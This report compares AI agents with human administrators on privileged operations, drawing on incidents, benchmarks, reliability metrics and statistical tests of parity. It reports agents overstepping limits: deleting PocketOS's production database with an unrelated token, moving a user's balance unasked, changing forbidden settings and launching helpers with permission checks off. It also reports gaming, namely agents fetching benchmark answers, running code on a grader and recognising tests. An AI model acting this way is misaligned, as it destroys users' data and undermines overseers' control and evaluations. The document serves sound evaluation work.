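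Suppose 1,000 administrators cause 20 misuse incidents a year, and ten of them cause 15 of those incidents. The average is 0.02 incidents per administrator, but the ten cause 1.5 each and the other 990 cause about 0.005 each. An agent that caused 0.01 incidents a year while doing one administrator's work would have half the average rate, but about twice the rate of the 990. The company could also prevent three quarters of the human incidents by removing ten people's access, if it could identify them in advance.

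Some of this concentration may come from differences in exposure. A person who moves thousands of files a week has more chances to break a rule than one who moves ten, even if both break rules at the same rate per file.

Copies of one AI agent run on the same model, so their risks differ mainly because of their permissions, instructions and tasks. A company therefore can't dismiss the worst individuals, as it can with employees, and would have to look for risky configurations instead.

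### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the following day, while the outage continued.

PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent ran into a credential problem during a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate system for testing. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It needed an access token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions.

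The agent then sent Railway a single command, which took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups stored on the same volume. Railway did not ask for confirmation.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

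Railway later recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate backups off site for disasters, but the agent's command had made the backups look unavailable. Users who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, whereas a command like the agent's took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both.

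Crane writes that Railway offers no way to limit what a token can do. Abdelwahab says that more limited tokens existed, but that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to choose. Both have a stake in the dispute, since Crane was considering legal action and Railway had customers to reassure.

The deletion was overreach, because nobody had asked for it. It may also have involved an honest error, since the agent later wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. The outage was long because the token had excessive permissions, the command took effect immediately, and the backups were on the same volume as the data. A person with the same token could have caused the same damage, although most engineers would probably have asked before using a credential they found in an unrelated file.

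Incident collections give different outcomes for the PocketOS deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page reports that Railway helped recover the data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary from three days after the deletion, lists "significant data loss". *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), written a month later, reports that some data was permanently lost. Anyone who graded severity from the last two accounts would record permanent data loss, but PocketOS actually had a long outage.

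A case from July 2026 had a more ordinary cause but a worse outcome. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for a test database. The Russian title quotes the agent's message, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." Backups restored only some of the data.

Mistaking one system for another is a common honest error, similar to the one volunteers made in the 2001 disk experiment when they pulled out a working disk. If the developer had asked the agent to wipe the test database, the agent did its assigned task on the wrong system. If not, it also overreached. PocketOS's agent strayed further from its assignment, but PocketOS recovered all its data and the developer did not.

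### Collections of agent incidents

Halamish and Tokarev, of the data security company Cyera, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and sort the reports, then reviewed the results by hand. They describe 344 as verified cases relevant to businesses, and say that in 188 of those an AI system did harm without an outside attacker.

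| Type of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 |
| Broken access controls, bypassed limits and excessive privileges | 59 |
| Service or physical disruption | 30 |
| Silent corruption, such as invented records | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

The categories add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Many of the cases also have little to do with privileged tasks. They include self-driving taxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and a trading agent that lost 62% of its capital in 17 days. The 65 deletions are the most relevant group.

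Several of the examples are reports by single users on the public GitHub page for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These reports may well be accurate, but outsiders may not have checked them. An agent without such a page probably gets fewer public reports for the same number of failures, so the collection can't show which agents are most dangerous.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. They connect the increase with the spread of coding agents in companies. The failure rate could have fallen even as incidents increased. For example, it would have halved if incidents rose fivefold while agent use rose tenfold. Cyera sells protection against these incidents, so it has an interest in presenting the increase as alarming.

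The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. Halamish and Tokarev suspect that companies rarely disclose leaked secrets or excessive permissions, because they can often reverse the change before anyone outside notices. People also delete databases by accident, but those cases are much less likely to make the news, and there seems to be no comparable list of them. Without one, we can't conclude from the 65 deletions that agents delete data more often than people do.

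Surveys depend less on publicity. A Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by the AI security company Zenity, found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organisations and that 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. But these figures depend heavily on how many agents each organisation has. If every agent had an independent 1% chance per year of exceeding its permissions, 9.6% of organisations with ten agents would report at least one case, compared with 53% of those with 75 agents.

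### Usage data as a denominator

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy provides exposure data that the incident collections lack, including an estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions looked irreversible. But it doesn't report how many of those actions went wrong, and it covers one company's customers over a much shorter period than Cyera's collection.

Together, the two sources allow only a very rough estimate of how often agents make harmful deletions. Suppose agents at all companies made 1 to 10 billion tool calls (an invented range) between September 2023 and May 2026, and 0.8% of them, or 8 to 80 million, were irreversible. If the 65 deletions were the only harmful ones, there was one per 123,000 to 1.23 million irreversible actions. If only one harmful deletion in a hundred became public, there was one per 1,230 to 12,300. These estimates differ by a factor of up to 1,000, so they could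 not show whether agents are safer than people even if the human rate were known precisely.

Microsoft's figure of 1.5 million incidents processed by its operations agent could also serve as a denominator, but calculating a rate would require knowing how many of those incidents the agent made worse.

Companies can get better figures from their own logs. A company could compare the tasks it assigned to people and to agents over the same period, counting for each group how many involved an action nobody had requested. If agents did this in 6 of 4,000 tasks, their overreach rate would be 1.5 per 1,000 tasks. The company would have to log people's actions as thoroughly as agents' actions, or it would miss more cases by people than by agents.

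### Motive and overreach

Investigators looking for a human insider's motive can check for payments, a grudge or a new job at a competitor. An agent's motive is harder to define. It could mean the reasons it wrote before acting, the explanation it gave afterwards, or a tendency that appears when testers repeat the situation with small changes.

Explanations given after an incident are weak evidence of its cause. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and that "you never asked me to delete anything". Crane calls this a confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to take the details "with a grain of salt", because some of them come from the chatbot. A language model will usually give a plausible explanation when asked, whether or not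 it matches what led to the action.

In its explanation, the agent also claimed to have broken a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool that tracks changes to code, but deleting a storage volume isn't a git command. Text the model wrote before the deletion would be better evidence because it couldn't be a response to Crane's question, but it could still leave out part of what led to the command.

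Of the human motives in Verizon's data, convenience probably best matches how agents behave. Halamish and Tokarev attribute most of their cases to agents that put completing the task ahead of the organisation's security. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem* similarly describes AI systems that interpret a user's intent in a way that seems correct but violates constraints. An employee who emails files home and an agent that uses someone else's token both break a rule to get the work done. This similarity in behaviour doesn't show that the agent has a motive in the human sense.

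Classifying incidents by motive can also bias the comparison. If a company counts only malicious incidents, its agent will probably have a perfect record, because malice is hard to establish for an agent. If the company counts all of the agent's overreach but only its staff's malicious incidents, the agent will look worse than it should, because the count leaves out staff who overstepped their authority for convenience.

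Overreach is safer to count because it doesn't depend on motive. In one of Halamish and Tokarev's examples, a user asked Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency trading position. The agent also moved nearly all of the user's available balance, about 1,446 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar), into another of the user's accounts. This went beyond the request, whether the agent misread it or treated the transfer as a useful extra step.

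Overreach is harder to judge when the assignment is vague. If a ticket reads only "fix the login problem", reviewers may disagree about whether restarting the database was part of the job. The company can reduce these disagreements by listing in advance the actions that always need explicit permission, such as deleting data, granting access or using a credential from outside the task. Two reviewers could then judge the remaining cases separately, again without knowing who did the work.

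An overreach count also misses harm an operator does on purpose while staying within the assignment. An engineer with a grudge could write a migration that corrupts a few customer records, and an agent could in principle do the same. Reviewers would probably record either case as an honest error unless they noticed a pattern, such as repeated mistakes affecting the same customer.

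## Testing agents and people on the same operator tasks

Controlled tests record how many times a task was attempted, which incident records don't. Researchers have built several such tests for AI agents that repair running systems. In one of the newest, the best agent repaired 64.3% of faults, but nobody has measured how experienced engineers score on it.

### How a live operations test works

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) starts each attempt by renting a fresh machine and installing a complete application on it, such as an online shop or a workplace chat system made of 45 services. A load generator then steadily sends the application artificial requests. The test program introduces a fault, which may be a bad setting, a defect in the code or a problem that develops while the system runs.

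The agent has an hour, a short description of the problem, read-only access to logs and measurements, and a limited set of repair commands. After it finishes, requests continue for three minutes while the program measures errors and delays. The program also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It then checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed nothing outside the permitted scope. The agent must pass all of these checks. The machine can be discarded after the test.

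Checking how the system behaves is safer than checking whether an alarm has stopped. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in an older benchmark, ITBench, by restarting everything until the alert cleared. Fu and colleagues also validate the test for each task by requiring that a known correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

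### Results from three benchmarks

SREGym, published in May 2026, has 90 problems, ranging from a wrong port number to a failing disk. It can also add noise, meaning brief, unrelated disturbances that clear up by themselves. The best combination of agent and model, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of the problems without noise and 53.7% with it. On the 13 problems with unfamiliar kinds of failure, such as hardware faults or several faults at once, it succeeded 28% of the time without noise and 49% with it. The higher score with noise is probably due to the small number of problems.

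In the failing-disk problem, neither Claude Code nor Stratus, a specialised repair agent, proposed examining the disk. People find such faults hard too. In the 2004 auction-site experiment, three of the four experts who looked for a disk fault missed it. Agents also repaired 22% to 62% of the problems they had misdiagnosed, so a successful repair doesn't show that an agent understood the fault.

SREGym's repair check tests whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy. It does not separately test for collateral damage, so an agent could presumably pass after granting someone far too much access.

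*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether agents can cope with a stream of overlapping faults. About sixty faults arrive within an hour, with around six active at any time, and each lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the benchmark removes it. For each fault, an agent can earn a third of a point for linking it to the right alerts, another third for then locating the cause, and the last third for then repairing it.

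The best system scored 41.3 out of 100. It groups alerts by fixed rules and calls a language model once every two minutes. A system that used only fixed rules came second, with 33.5. No system repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time. The language models were Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and each run had a budget of under $8, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest agents.

SRE-Marathon deals with harmful side effects in three ways. It halves the score of any run in which the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading protected secrets. The penalty is the same for one attempt as for twenty, and no agent made any. It also reports the share of an agent's interventions that went beyond the services affected by the incident, which reached 35% for one agent. Finally, it compares the number of failed or slow customer requests with the number in a run where nobody intervenes.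 With one agent, the number was about 50% higher. This comparison is especially useful to a company where nobody would otherwise respond until the office opens.

Incident-Arena, from October, has only 20 tasks, but Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 attempts with ten combinations of model and agent software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 64.3% at its best reasoning setting. Averaged over all settings, it passed 59% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%. Each model had 60 attempts per setting, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain.

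In 448 attempts (15% of the total), agents changed a setting that the task did not permit them to change. Most of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault, and 51 affected protected database settings. An attempt fails if it includes any such change, even if the service recovers. But the instructions are brief and the checks are hidden, so some of these changes may have been reasonable guesses that a colleague would have forgiven.

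Knowing when to stop was a bigger problem for the agent. It took every action in the reference repair in 1,638 attempts, but 672 of them still failed. In about half of those failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept adjusting settings it had already fixed.

| | SREGym | SRE-Marathon | Incident-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
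| Test | 90 separate problems | About 60 overlapping faults | 20 separate tasks |
| Models include | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Best result | 60.7% diagnosed and repaired | 41.3 out of 100 | 64.3% repaired within limits |
| Effect of harmful side effects on the score | None unless the system ends up unhealthy | Halved for a forbidden attempt | Attempt fails |
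| People attempted the tasks | No | No | No |

### What a human score would mean

The best agent repairs 64.3% of the faults in Incident-Arena. If a company's engineers would repair 95% of them, the agent fails about seven times as often as they do, but if they would repair only 50%, the agent is the better choice, at least on these tasks.

The choice of tasks can also favour one side. Fu and colleagues aimed for tasks that expose weaknesses in leading AI models, so agents would probably do worse relative to people on these tasks than on a random sample of a company's incidents. SRE-Marathon would probably favour agents, because few engineers could investigate a new fault every minute. A low human score on it would mostly reflect the pace, not how reliable the engineers are on an ordinary shift.

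*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested human database administrators and automated systems on 106 scenarios in which something had gone wrong in a running PostgreSQL database. The administrators safely repaired the database in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. Across all automated runs, 19.6% restored the database but only 12.4% did so safely, which suggests that over a third of the successful repairs broke a safety constraint.

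Small differences in conditions can't explain a gap of 75 points, although the gap would mean less if the administrators had more time or already knew the scenarios. Stronger models have also come out since the study appeared in July. Each system attempted each scenario only once, for a total of 848 automated runs, so the results don't measure whether an agent would succeed twice in a row.

People don't always outperform agents in other kinds of work. For *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of office tasks, people took the agent's place, with the same inbox, documents, deadlines, simulated coworkers and grader. In one part, 21 people each did eight tasks in random order, using an AI assistant for half of the tasks. Excluding sessions with technical problems, they scored 39.1% alone and 59.6% with the assistant. Giving people an assistant can therefore raise the human baseline by about 20 points.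 In another part, even people with the assistant scored below the best models working alone. On *AppSci-Bench*, where people also had an AI assistant, the agent scored below the better of two human attempts on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average pass rate also doesn't show how success is spread across tasks. An agent that passes 64.3% of attempts might always solve the same 64.3% of tasks, in which case a company could give it only those. Or it might have a 64.3% chance of passing each attempt at any task, independent of its other attempts. In that case, it would pass at least one of three attempts at a task 95% of the time, but all three only 27% of the time.

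Developers can make an agent look better by reporting how often it succeeds at least once in *k* tries. That number is useful when a failed try does no harm and somebody can recognise the successful one, as when an agent drafts a script that an engineer tests before use. It is misleading for a task like deleting old records from a live database, where a failed try may leave nothing to retry on. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting the share of tasks on which the system succeeds in all *k* tries.

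### Measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. It defines twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The measures most relevant to privileged tasks are fairly simple, but some of them give odd results when used alone.

**Outcome consistency** measures whether repeated attempts at a task end the same way. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the overall score is the average over tasks. With five attempts, a task's score is 1 if all five end alike, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do.

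An early version of the paper had a mistake in this formula. It divided an estimate of variance, which is *k*/(*k* − 1) times the observed variance *p*(1 − *p*), by the observed variance. For five attempts with mixed results, the ratio was always 1.25, so the score was 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the formula raised to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. Four readers spotted the error. Because of it, older figures for outcome consistency are not comparable with current ones.

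An agent that always fails has *p* = 0 and a perfect consistency of 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend this because they want to measure consistency separately from ability, and a company can at least plan around an agent that always fails at the same things. But it means that an agent can score higher on consistency than a much more accurate one. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate model (16.7%) has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while a model with 71.1% accuracy has 0.71.

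**Robustness** is accuracy under altered conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. To alter the conditions, the researchers cause tool failures, rename or reorder data, or reword the instructions. An agent whose accuracy falls from 50% to 45% scores 0.9, and one whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, even though the second agent is more accurate in both conditions.

**Predictability** depends on the confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, that the agent states after each task. If *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)². An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time scores 0.84. Its confidence is accurate on average but useless for choosing which changes an engineer should check. The agent that always fails gets another perfect score if it always reports zero confidence.

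**Compliance** is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks none of the stated rules, as judged by a language model. The **harm score** covers only the tasks with a violation. It gives the worst violation in each a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 for low, medium or high severity, and subtracts the average weight from 1. The combined safety score is

1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score).

Suppose one agent breaks a rule on 4% of tasks, always with low severity, and another breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, always with high severity. Both get a safety score of 0.99 (1 − 0.04 × 0.25 and 1 − 0.01 × 1), because the score treats a high-severity violation as four times as bad as a low-severity one. In the earlier example of the company with 40 operators, a serious failure cost 500 times as much as an ordinary one, so that company would need its own weights.

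The harm score can also get worse when an agent improves. An agent with four minor violations and one severe one scores 0.6. If the developer eliminates the four minor ones, the score falls to 0, although the agent now does less harm. Evaluators therefore need to report both numbers alongside the count of serious failures. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging can hide rare disasters.

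The latest results cover 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted 165 research questions and 26 airline customer-service tasks five times. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. The newest models were noticeably more accurate than earlier ones, but only slightly more reliable on customer service. On the research questions, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rewording an instruction still hurt many models' performance more than a technical fault did.

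Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability is improving more slowly than accuracy. The two scales are hard to compare, however, because reliability has much less room to rise. A model that fails most tasks already scores 0.69 on reliability, partly because it fails consistently. The gap to a perfect score is 58% smaller for the best result than for the worst on reliability, and 76% smaller on accuracy, so reliability still lags, but by less than in the raw scores.

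In *New Paper*, a summary of the early version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan give some reasons they could be wrong. Unpredictable failures might stop mattering if agents became accurate enough, which they think would take 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised high-stakes work. Reliability would also be perfect in about three years if it kept rising in a straight line. They doubt that trend will continue, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The published scores also come from customer service and web research, which are very different from database administration, so a company would do better to apply the measures to its own tasks than to rely on those scores.

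### Testing for overreach

Some tests check whether agents go beyond their instructions. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 routine operations tasks, such as restarting a service or deleting old files, and worded each in 32 ways. Some versions name the exact target, while others use a phrase like "the old one" that could mean several objects. A program finds what changed on the system during the task and checks it against a list of what should change and a list of what must stay the same.

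Five combinations of agent and model, most of them using small models, changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 27% to 46% of all runs. The range was 56% to 68% among runs in which the agent acted. Fu and colleagues quote this higher range as if it covered all runs.

Vague targets caused most of the failures. When the instruction named the exact target, 68% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and within limits, compared with 9% for the vaguest wording. Agents acted about as often on shared production systems, where a mistake would spread, as on contained ones (64.0% and 65.5% of runs). Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification in 38% to 45% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%.

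Ji and colleagues made many instructions vague on purpose, so these rates don't predict how often agents overreach at work. No people took the test. Like an agent, an engineer told to delete "the old one" can only ask or guess, so the most informative figure for people would be how often engineers ask.

Developers run their own tests before releasing a model, for example to see whether it works around a permission check that blocks its task. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos 5 acknowledges that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals. Its analysis of the model's internal activity suggests that the model represents these actions as transgressive while carrying them out. If so, at least some of them are overreach rather than honest errors. Internal activity recorded during the action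 is better evidence than an explanation written afterward, like the one from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database.

The September card covers the next version, Mythos 5.1. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on that card, reports that the model sometimes overstated what users had authorised and, in less than 0.01% of cases, launched helper agents with their permission checks turned off. If that happened in 0.01% of changes, a company whose agent makes 100,000 changes a year would have ten such cases annually. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. There seems to be no published figure for how often human administrators turn off a permission check to finish a job, so we couldn't compare the two even with a precise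 rate for agents.

### The ARTEMIS experiment

The best precedent for testing both groups in a realistic setting comes from penetration testing, where people look for security holes with the owner's permission. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes an experiment on Stanford's computer science network in which ten professionals and several AI agents started with an ordinary student's access and received the same instructions. Jones (2025) reports that an agent system called ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Jones's account, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, is from Gray Swan, a security company that sells tests of AI agents.

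Whether an agent carried out the task depended heavily on the software around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Code refused the task immediately, but ARTEMIS carried it out without refusing. OpenAI's Codex stopped after 17 minutes. Each result applies to a particular combination of model, software and instructions, so a company has to test the exact combination it plans to use.

Both sides had ten hours, but ARTEMIS could do more in that time because it ran almost three helper agents at once on average, and sometimes eight. It was the only participant, human or AI, still submitting findings after eight and a half hours. The extra capacity is an advantage if the company would deploy the agent in the same way, but it doesn't mean that each action was better.

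The experiment has several limits as a model for operator tests. Ten people are too few for a firm statistical conclusion, and ten hours is short for work that usually takes one to two weeks. The network's IT staff knew about the experiment and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so neither the agents nor the people faced normal defences. The main result was a ranking of how well participants found security holes, but an operator test also has to count harm, including harm done during a successful repair. It should also use a disposable copy of the network, because one participant's changes to a live network can make the next participant's task easier or harder.

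### Designing a test for both groups

A company could build 30 scenarios from its own past tickets, with each type appearing about as often as it does in practice, and add a separate group of dangerous ones. A few scenarios should have nothing to fix or include a request the operator should refuse. Incident-Arena has no cases where the correct response is to change nothing, so it can't detect an agent that always changes something.

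If 20 operators each take six scenarios, they make 120 attempts in total, four per scenario. The agent also attempts each scenario four times, always on a fresh copy. The company assigns scenarios to operators at random and varies their order, so that tired or well-practised people don't end up with all the hard ones.

Agents and staff need the same ticket, permissions, tools, documentation and time limit. Staff will know things that the documentation omits. The company should keep that advantage in the test if it would exist after deployment, but should give the agent any background information the agent would receive at work. Both groups should be able to ask questions of the same colleague, who answers from prepared notes. Otherwise, the test penalises careful agents and staff who would ask before deleting anything. Safeguards should be on for both groups or off for both.

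A program can grade most outcomes by comparing the system before and after the task. Two reviewers can then judge the remaining cases of possible overreach without knowing whether an agent or a person did the work. The company should first remove the timing, comments and typing errors from the record, because a stream of perfectly typed commands two seconds apart is obviously not a person's. It can also ask the reviewers to guess who did each task, to check whether they can still tell.

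Testing people costs far more than testing agents. At an hour each, 120 attempts take one person three working weeks, whereas an agent's attempt in Incident-Arena cost between $0.81 and $6.27 on average, depending on the model. But the company can use the human results for longer. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system may no longer hold once its model, instructions or tools change. When the company updates the agent, it has to repeat only the agent tests, as long as the scenarios and the staff's way of working remain much the same.

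### Why people cannot repeat a task

An agent with no memory of earlier attempts can face the same fault a hundred times as if it were new. A person who has traced a fault to a wrong port number will check the port first the next time, so a second attempt measures memory more than skill. Waiting months between attempts helps a little, but people remember striking failures, and the system will have changed by then.

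Human consistency is hard to measure when each person attempts a scenario only once. Suppose ten engineers attempt one scenario and five succeed. Those five may succeed every time and the others never, or each engineer may have a 50% chance. The formula for outcome consistency gives 0 in both cases, but in the first case every engineer is perfectly consistent and the company only needs to send one who succeeds. For a single agent, a score of 0 means its results are unpredictable, so comparing the two scores would be unfair to the engineers.

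A partial solution is to create several versions of each scenario, with the same kind of fault in different services, and give each engineer two or three of them. The agent should take the same versions. The results will still reflect small differences in difficulty as well as consistency, and people learn from one version to the next. The overall failure rate is easier to compare because each person only has to attempt a scenario once. Running the agent more times gives a more precise estimate of its failure rate on the chosen scenarios, but it can't replace testing a wider range of scenarios.

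### Tests that models recognise

Some models can tell a test from real work. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Needham and co-authors that Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one test and one real case, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, its measured rate of overreach will be too low.

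Suppose an agent overreaches on 3% of real tasks, and engineers on 2%. If the agent recognises half of the test scenarios and never overreaches in those, its test result is 1.5%, and it looks safer than the engineers. An agent could also overreach more often in tests than in real work because it treats the system as a harmless copy. People also know they are in a test, which may make them more careful or more casual than usual. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

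Recognizing a benchmark can also help an agent cheat. When the Princeton researchers checked their research-question benchmark, they found that file names revealed which benchmark it was, that agents could access a file containing the answers, and that agents had often looked up the answers online. In an early version of Incident-Arena, an agent ran its own code on the grading machine.

Fu and colleagues try to keep agents from recognising the test by writing plain, brief instructions without the formatting typical of AI-written text, and by blocking access to sites that host the applications' code. Clark and colleagues hide the software that injects the faults. A company can go further by using its own tickets, server names and traffic. It can also compare how often the agent overreaches in the test with how often it does so in logs of similar low-risk real work. If overreach is much more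 common in the logs, the test result is too favourable to compare with people's results.

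## How much evidence a claim of parity needs

Even a test that the agent mistakes for real work can easily miss a large difference if it produces few results. Suppose a company's staff and an agent each make 100 comparable changes, and the staff fail on 5 and the agent on 9. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from the agent failing 3 percentage points less often than the staff to 11 points more often.

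Concluding from this that the agent is as reliable as the staff would be a mistake. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that a non-significant result is a lack of evidence for a difference, not evidence that there is none. The mistake is common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 reports on whether treatments were equivalent, 59 of which claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference. The mistake also rewards poor testing, because a company that tests fewer changes is less likely to find a significant difference.

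### Non-inferiority tests

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the agent is unacceptably worse than people, and the agent passes only if the results rule this out. The company first has to fix a non-inferiority margin *δ*, which is how much worse than the baseline the agent may be and still count as equal. If the true failure rates are *p*_A for the agent and *p*_H for people, the two hypotheses are:

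- *H*₀: *p*_A − *p*_H ≥ *δ* (the agent is unacceptably worse)
- *H*₁: *p*_A − *p*_H < *δ* (the agent is better, equal or worse by less than the margin)

The European Medicines Agency recommends calculating a 95% confidence interval for the difference and requiring the whole interval to lie on the acceptable side of the margin, *δ*. Under this rule, an agent whose failure rate is exactly *δ* higher than people's has a 2.5% chance of passing.

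Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point, each side makes 2,000 changes, and the staff fail on 100 of theirs (5%).

| Agent's failures | Difference in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (4%) | −1.0 | −2.3 to 0.3 | Passes |
| 100 (5%) | 0 | −1.4 to 1.4 | Inconclusive |
| 160 (8%) | 3.0 | 1.5 to 4.5 | Worse than the margin allows |

The second agent did exactly as well as the staff but doesn't pass, because its true failure rate could still be 1.4 percentage points higher than theirs. Each side would have to make about 7,500 changes for an agent that really is as reliable as the staff to have an 80% chance of passing. If the agent's true failure rate were 4%, about 1,700 changes each would be enough.

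In a very large test, an agent can be measurably worse than people and still pass. If the agent fails on 5.5% of 50,000 changes and people fail on 5% of the same number, the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 0.8 points, which is above zero but below the margin. The choice of margin therefore needs a justification, and EMA says that no single rule covers all cases. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of AI decision models, uses a margin of 2 points but recommends a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compares agents with top human performers at working out how unfamiliar software works, and allows the agents to score up to 1 point lower on its scale of understanding.

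A margin that suits ordinary failures can be far too wide for serious ones. The company with 40 operators has a serious failure in 0.05% of its changes. A 1-percentage-point margin would allow the agent a rate of 1.05%, which is 21 times the human rate. For serious failures, the calculations below use a margin of zero, so the upper bound on the agent's rate must be no higher than the human rate.

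### What a clean record shows

Serious failures are so rare that a test may contain none at all. If the agent's true rate is *p* and the changes are independent, the chance of getting through *n* changes without a serious failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Drug researchers call this the rule of three and use it to estimate how common a side effect could be if it never appeared in a trial. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

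The company's staff had 10 serious failures in 20,000 changes, or 1 in 2,000, so the agent needs about 6,000 changes with no serious failures to show that its rate is no higher. If the company allows one serious failure, the agent needs about 9,500 changes, and if it allows two, about 12,600, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74 and 6.30 respectively. At the stricter confidence level of the non-inferiority test above, the agent would need about 7,400 changes with no serious failures.

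These tests rarely pass an agent that is only as safe as the staff, and they also fail many agents that are safer.

| Agent's true rate of serious failures, compared with the staff's | 6,000 changes, none allowed | 9,500 changes, one allowed | 12,600 changes, two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% of it | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| 50% of it | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 20% of it | 55% | 75% | 87% |
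| 10% of it | 74% | 92% | 97% |

*Chance that the agent passes.*

Even an agent ten times safer than the staff has a 26% chance of failing the clean test, so a failed test is weak evidence that an agent is dangerous. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, gives the verdict "inconclusive" in such cases. In one of its examples, the agent had to pass 85% of runs, but the lower limit of its confidence interval was 78.9%.

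The company has to choose one of the three tests beforehand. Suppose it plans for 6,000 clean changes but extends the test to 9,500 after one failure and to 12,600 after a second. An agent no safer than the staff would then have a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%. Sequential tests allow a company to look at the results early without this problem, because they account for the extra looks. *Physical AI* describes one that cut the number of trials by up to 32% in comparisons of robot control systems.

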